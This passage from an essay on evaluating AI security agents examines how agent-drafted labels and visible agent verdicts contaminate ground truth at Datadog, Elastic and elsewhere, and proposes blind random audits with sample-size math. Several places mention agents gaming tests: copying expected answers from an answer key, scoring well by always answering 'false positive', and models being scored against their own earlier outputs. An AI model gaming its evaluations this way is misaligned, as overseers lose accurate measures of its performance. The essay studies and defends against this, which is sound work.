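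Inter-rater agreement, the usual check on label quality, would not have caught this, because agreement rises when everyone leans toward the same suggestion. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people endorsed was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. A team could mistake the contamination for an improvement in its labels.

The workers weren't experts, and many of the tags depended on interpretation. Security analysts checking a factual claim should be harder to sway, though Bono's results suggest they are still quite susceptible.

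### When the agent writes the ticket

The agent can also influence the explanation in the ticket. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied six analysts who used an agent on live alerts at a university security center. The agent investigated each alert and drafted a closing report. Across 108 tickets, the median similarity between the agent's draft and the report the analyst filed was 96.7%. A report written from scratch would score about 50%, because it would mention the same addresses and machines.

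The analysts kept the agent's verdict on only 72 of the 108 tickets, so they weren't simply approving everything. Most of their changes replaced "uncertain" with "benign". However, the paper's counts imply that they kept all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, but nobody reinvestigated those tickets. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts "were not independent evaluators" and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets.

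On 26 tickets, the analysts also deleted the agent's statement that it was unsure. They may have had good reason to, but developers who later use those tickets as a gold set will see a confident human verdict with reasoning that came largely from the agent.

Explicit ratings have the same weakness. *WARDEN* (2026), a master's thesis by Zane, reports that analysts rated 54 of an agent's 60 investigations as "OK". The analysts had chosen which alerts to give the agent, and they entered their ratings on the page that displayed its verdict. In 32 of the 60 cases, the agent's verdict was that a person should review the alert, and such a verdict is hard to call wrong. Zane describes the resulting 90% as analyst satisfaction, and it shouldn't be read as accuracy.

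### Datadog's agent drafts its own answer key

Datadog's agent drafts the labels that the company later tests it on. According to Barton, when a customer comments on one of the agent's investigations, the agent combines the comment with the records of that investigation, then writes the root cause and selects the queries for the snapshot. If the customer wrote only "it was slow", the agent works out which service was slow.

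Reviewers used to work out the root cause from raw signals. They now check the agent's draft, and the time per label fell by more than 95% in one week. A label that once took 40 minutes would now take less than two. That is enough time to see whether a draft is plausible, but probably not to trace a fault through the logs.

Datadog has since reduced human review further. Each draft gets confidence scores for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness, and people review only the drafts that score below a threshold. A wrong root cause with a high score can enter the answer key without anyone checking it. Barton justifies the change partly by "several alignment studies with human judges", but doesn't report their results, how many labels they covered, or whether the judges worked out the cause before seeing the draft.

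The labels still contain outside information. An engineer who has repaired an outage knows whether the repair worked, which is a better check than most security analysts get. Her comment is most useful when she tells the agent it was wrong and gives the real cause. If she merely approves a plausible explanation, the label may repeat the agent's mistake, and later versions will then score higher on the test for repeating it.

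### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic reports in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (security operations center) that its agents' verdicts on security alerts went from 60% to 92% correct. The model stayed the same, but the agents got more context, including instructions for each type of alert, details about the employee, and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the past 30 days.

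Elastic checks whether the agents were correct by comparing their verdict with the closure reason that the analyst handling the case has to select. The agents' verdict appears at the top of a summary in the case file and in the team's chat channel, and the software stops updating that summary once someone takes the case. The analyst could therefore see the agents' verdict before choosing her own.

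The two percentages may not be comparable either. When the agents were right 60% of the time, analysts had stopped reading the summaries, so their verdicts were close to blind. Once the agents improved, analysts began checking the summary and closing the case right away. Some of the rise could come from analysts agreeing with verdicts they would once have ignored.

If the agents' verdicts make a share d of disagreements disappear, the agreement with blind analysts would be:

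blind agreement = (measured agreement − d) / (1 − d)

In Bono's experiment, the share of analysts who rejected a wrong "not malicious" verdict fell from 83% to 54%, so about a third of the disagreements disappeared. If the effect were the same at Elastic, blind agreement would be about 88%, and most of the improvement would be real. If three quarters of the disagreements disappeared instead, blind agreement would be 68%. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer without collecting some blind labels.

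Elastic has since added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which fills in the closing notes and closes the case. The button came after the other changes, so it may not have affected the 92%, but it now makes agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing.

The case history has a benefit and a risk. At the university, the agent was unsure about 26 alerts that analysts closed as benign, and 15 of them came from one rule about a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no way to look this up. Elastic's design gives its agents that kind of local knowledge.

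The agents also pick up the analysts' habits. Elastic instructs the agents to treat the analyst's closure reason as the truth. If analysts wrongly close a few VPN alerts, the agents will learn to treat such alerts as harmless and say so in the next summary. If the analyst agrees, her closure joins the history. After 30 days, the original closures drop out, leaving only those that analysts made with the agents' verdict available.

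An agent can also agree with analysts by relying only on a rule's history. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times and produced 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" for that rule would score 96%. Elastic's post doesn't report how many attacks the agents missed.

### What these designs make possible

Both companies test more broadly than manual labeling would allow. The 20,000 labels for Datadog's weekly run, at half an hour each, would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of work for one person. A much smaller set could miss regressions like the one Datadog's full run exposed.

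Elastic's comparison takes almost no extra work, because analysts have to select a closure reason anyway. If the agents suddenly start disagreeing with analysts about one type of alert, the team can find out within days.

The companies can keep using imperfect labels for both purposes and collect independent ones as well. Datadog could draw 100 labels at random, including those with high confidence scores, and have engineers work out the cause from the original evidence without seeing the draft. If the draft was wrong in 5 of the 100, the error rate for the whole set would be roughly 2% to 11%. Elastic could do the same by hiding the summary on a random sample of alerts.

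### Blind labels on a random sample

To collect blind labels, software picks alerts at random as they arrive and hides the agent's verdict, summary and chat message from the analyst. She investigates and records her verdict and reasons. She then sees the agent's work and can change her verdict before closing the case. The team measures the agent against her first verdict, and the customer gets her final one.

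In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and then answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. So people can give an independent answer first and still benefit from the AI, but their second answer is no longer independent.

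The random sample has to include cases that the agent closed or the judge passed. Reviewing only rejected cases can hide a serious decline. In the earlier drift example, the judge rejected 310 of 1,000 reports in January, and experts would have agreed with 280, or 90%. In June it rejected about 250, and experts would have agreed with 89%. A team that checked only rejections would have seen almost no change, while the number of bad reports that passed rose from 120 to 225.

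In daily work, Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono recommends this, arguing that review would add little because analysts who see the product's verdict usually agree with it. This is a reasonable way to save time, but analysts who didn't see the verdict caught 83% of the phishing emails that the product would have wrongly cleared, so a blind review of a small sample would still be worthwhile.

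### How many blind reviews?

In the drift example, bad reports made up 17% of those that passed in January and 30% in June. Suppose the team knows the January figure and wants to detect a rise to 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₀ = 0.17 and p₁ = 0.30, the approximate number of reviews is:

n = [ (1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

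This gives about 75 reports, but an exact calculation gives about 80 because the number of bad reports has to be a whole number. The team draws 80 passed reports at random, experts grade them blind, and 21 or more bad ones trigger an alarm. If the true rate is still 17%, the sample will contain about 14 bad reports on average, and the chance of 21 or more is 2.4%. The rest of the 5% covers an unusually low count. If the rate has risen to 30%, the average is 24, and the chance of an alarm is 80%. At half an hour per report, the audit takes 40 hours.

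Detecting smaller changes takes far more reviews. A rise from 17% to 25% would take about 190, and a rise to 20% would take nearly 1,300. The calculation is also based on a known rate of 17%. If the team has to estimate that rate from a January sample, it needs about 166 reviews in each period.

Experts' mistakes increase the number of reviews needed. If they wrongly grade 10% of both good and bad reports, the difference between the two periods shrinks from 13 points to about 10, and the formula gives 140 reviews instead of 75. The effect could be large in practice, since Bono's unassisted analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails. Double labeling would make the blind labels more reliable.

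A team that repeats the 80-report audit every month has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. After an alarm, the team should draw a second sample before it retrains or withdraws the agent.

Missed attacks are too rare for an audit of this size to catch reliably. If 1% of the alerts that an agent closes are real attacks, a random sample of 80 will contain none of them 45% of the time. Sampling suspicious closures more heavily, or staging attacks, works better.

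### Old cases, new cases and traps

A random sample shows how well the agent is doing now, but it can't easily show whether the agent or the work has changed. To tell the two apart, the team can keep a fixed set of cases and labels, called a frozen core, and regularly replace the rest of the test set. If a new version of the agent does worse on the new cases but equally well on the core, the work may have become harder. If it does better only on the core, it may have been tuned to those cases.

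Tickets that predate the agent and have saved evidence are especially useful for the core, because no agent could have influenced their verdicts. The team can have current experts relabel a few core cases blind each year. If their verdicts differ from the old ones, the experts' standards may have changed.

The test set should also include a few cases that an agent can't pass without seeing the answer key, like the trap Wahi planted after agents copied the expected answers. For example, the developers could take an alert with inconclusive logs and write in the key that the employee had lent her laptop to a colleague named Martin. An agent that mentions Martin must have seen the key. A plain verdict is a weaker trap because an agent can guess it, but if two verdicts are equally likely, the chance of guessing ten cases in a row is about 1 in 1,000. The team leaves these cases out of the accuracy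 score.

### After a model change

Changing the model behind either the agent or the judge can make old error rates useless. If the judge changes, the team can run the old and new judges on the same stored reports and compare both sets of results with the blind labels. If the agent changes, experts need to label some of the new agent's reports. In both cases the team needs a new baseline for the audit, since the 17% applied to the old combination of agent and judge.

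Barton reports that Datadog ran Claude Opus 4.5 on its full set of labels within days of the model's release and found that some types of investigation improved while others got worse. But an earlier version of the agent had helped write many of the labels, so some of the apparent declines could be cases where the new model found a deeper or different cause that was correct. To check, engineers would have to investigate a sample of those failures, and some of the passes, without relying on the old explanation.

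### Fewer independent investigations

These safeguards require people who still investigate cases from the beginning, and successful agents leave them fewer cases to investigate that way. Of the 93 emails in Bono's sample, 82 were harmless. If the agent closed all 82, analysts would see only the other 11, each with the agent's verdict attached. New cases would still be added to the archive, but without independent human verdicts.

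CrowdStrike, whose analysts review and score its agent's decisions, expects automation to produce more expert labels because analysts will have more time for valuable alerts when AI handles the simple ones. That may be true for difficult attacks, but it won't provide independent labels for the alerts the agent closes as routine, where a missed intruder is least likely to be noticed.

Routine work may also keep analysts good at judging routine cases. In Bono's experiment, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than other analysts. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts handle such emails more often. Zane warns that heavy reliance on AI could erode analysts' skills. Neither measured a decline in skill over time, so skill loss remains a plausible concern.

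The university security center gave its agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because they were more likely to notice its mistakes. The center also employs students who learn the job by investigating alerts. If agents take over that work, fewer people may gain the experience they need to check an agent.

A company can reserve a random share of routine alerts for people to investigate without the agent. The number of reviews an audit needs barely depends on the total number of reports, so the 80 reviews in the audit would be 8% of 1,000 passed reports but only 0.8% of 10,000. Junior analysts could investigate the reserved alerts for practice, while an experienced colleague judges the same cases separately to supply the reference verdict.
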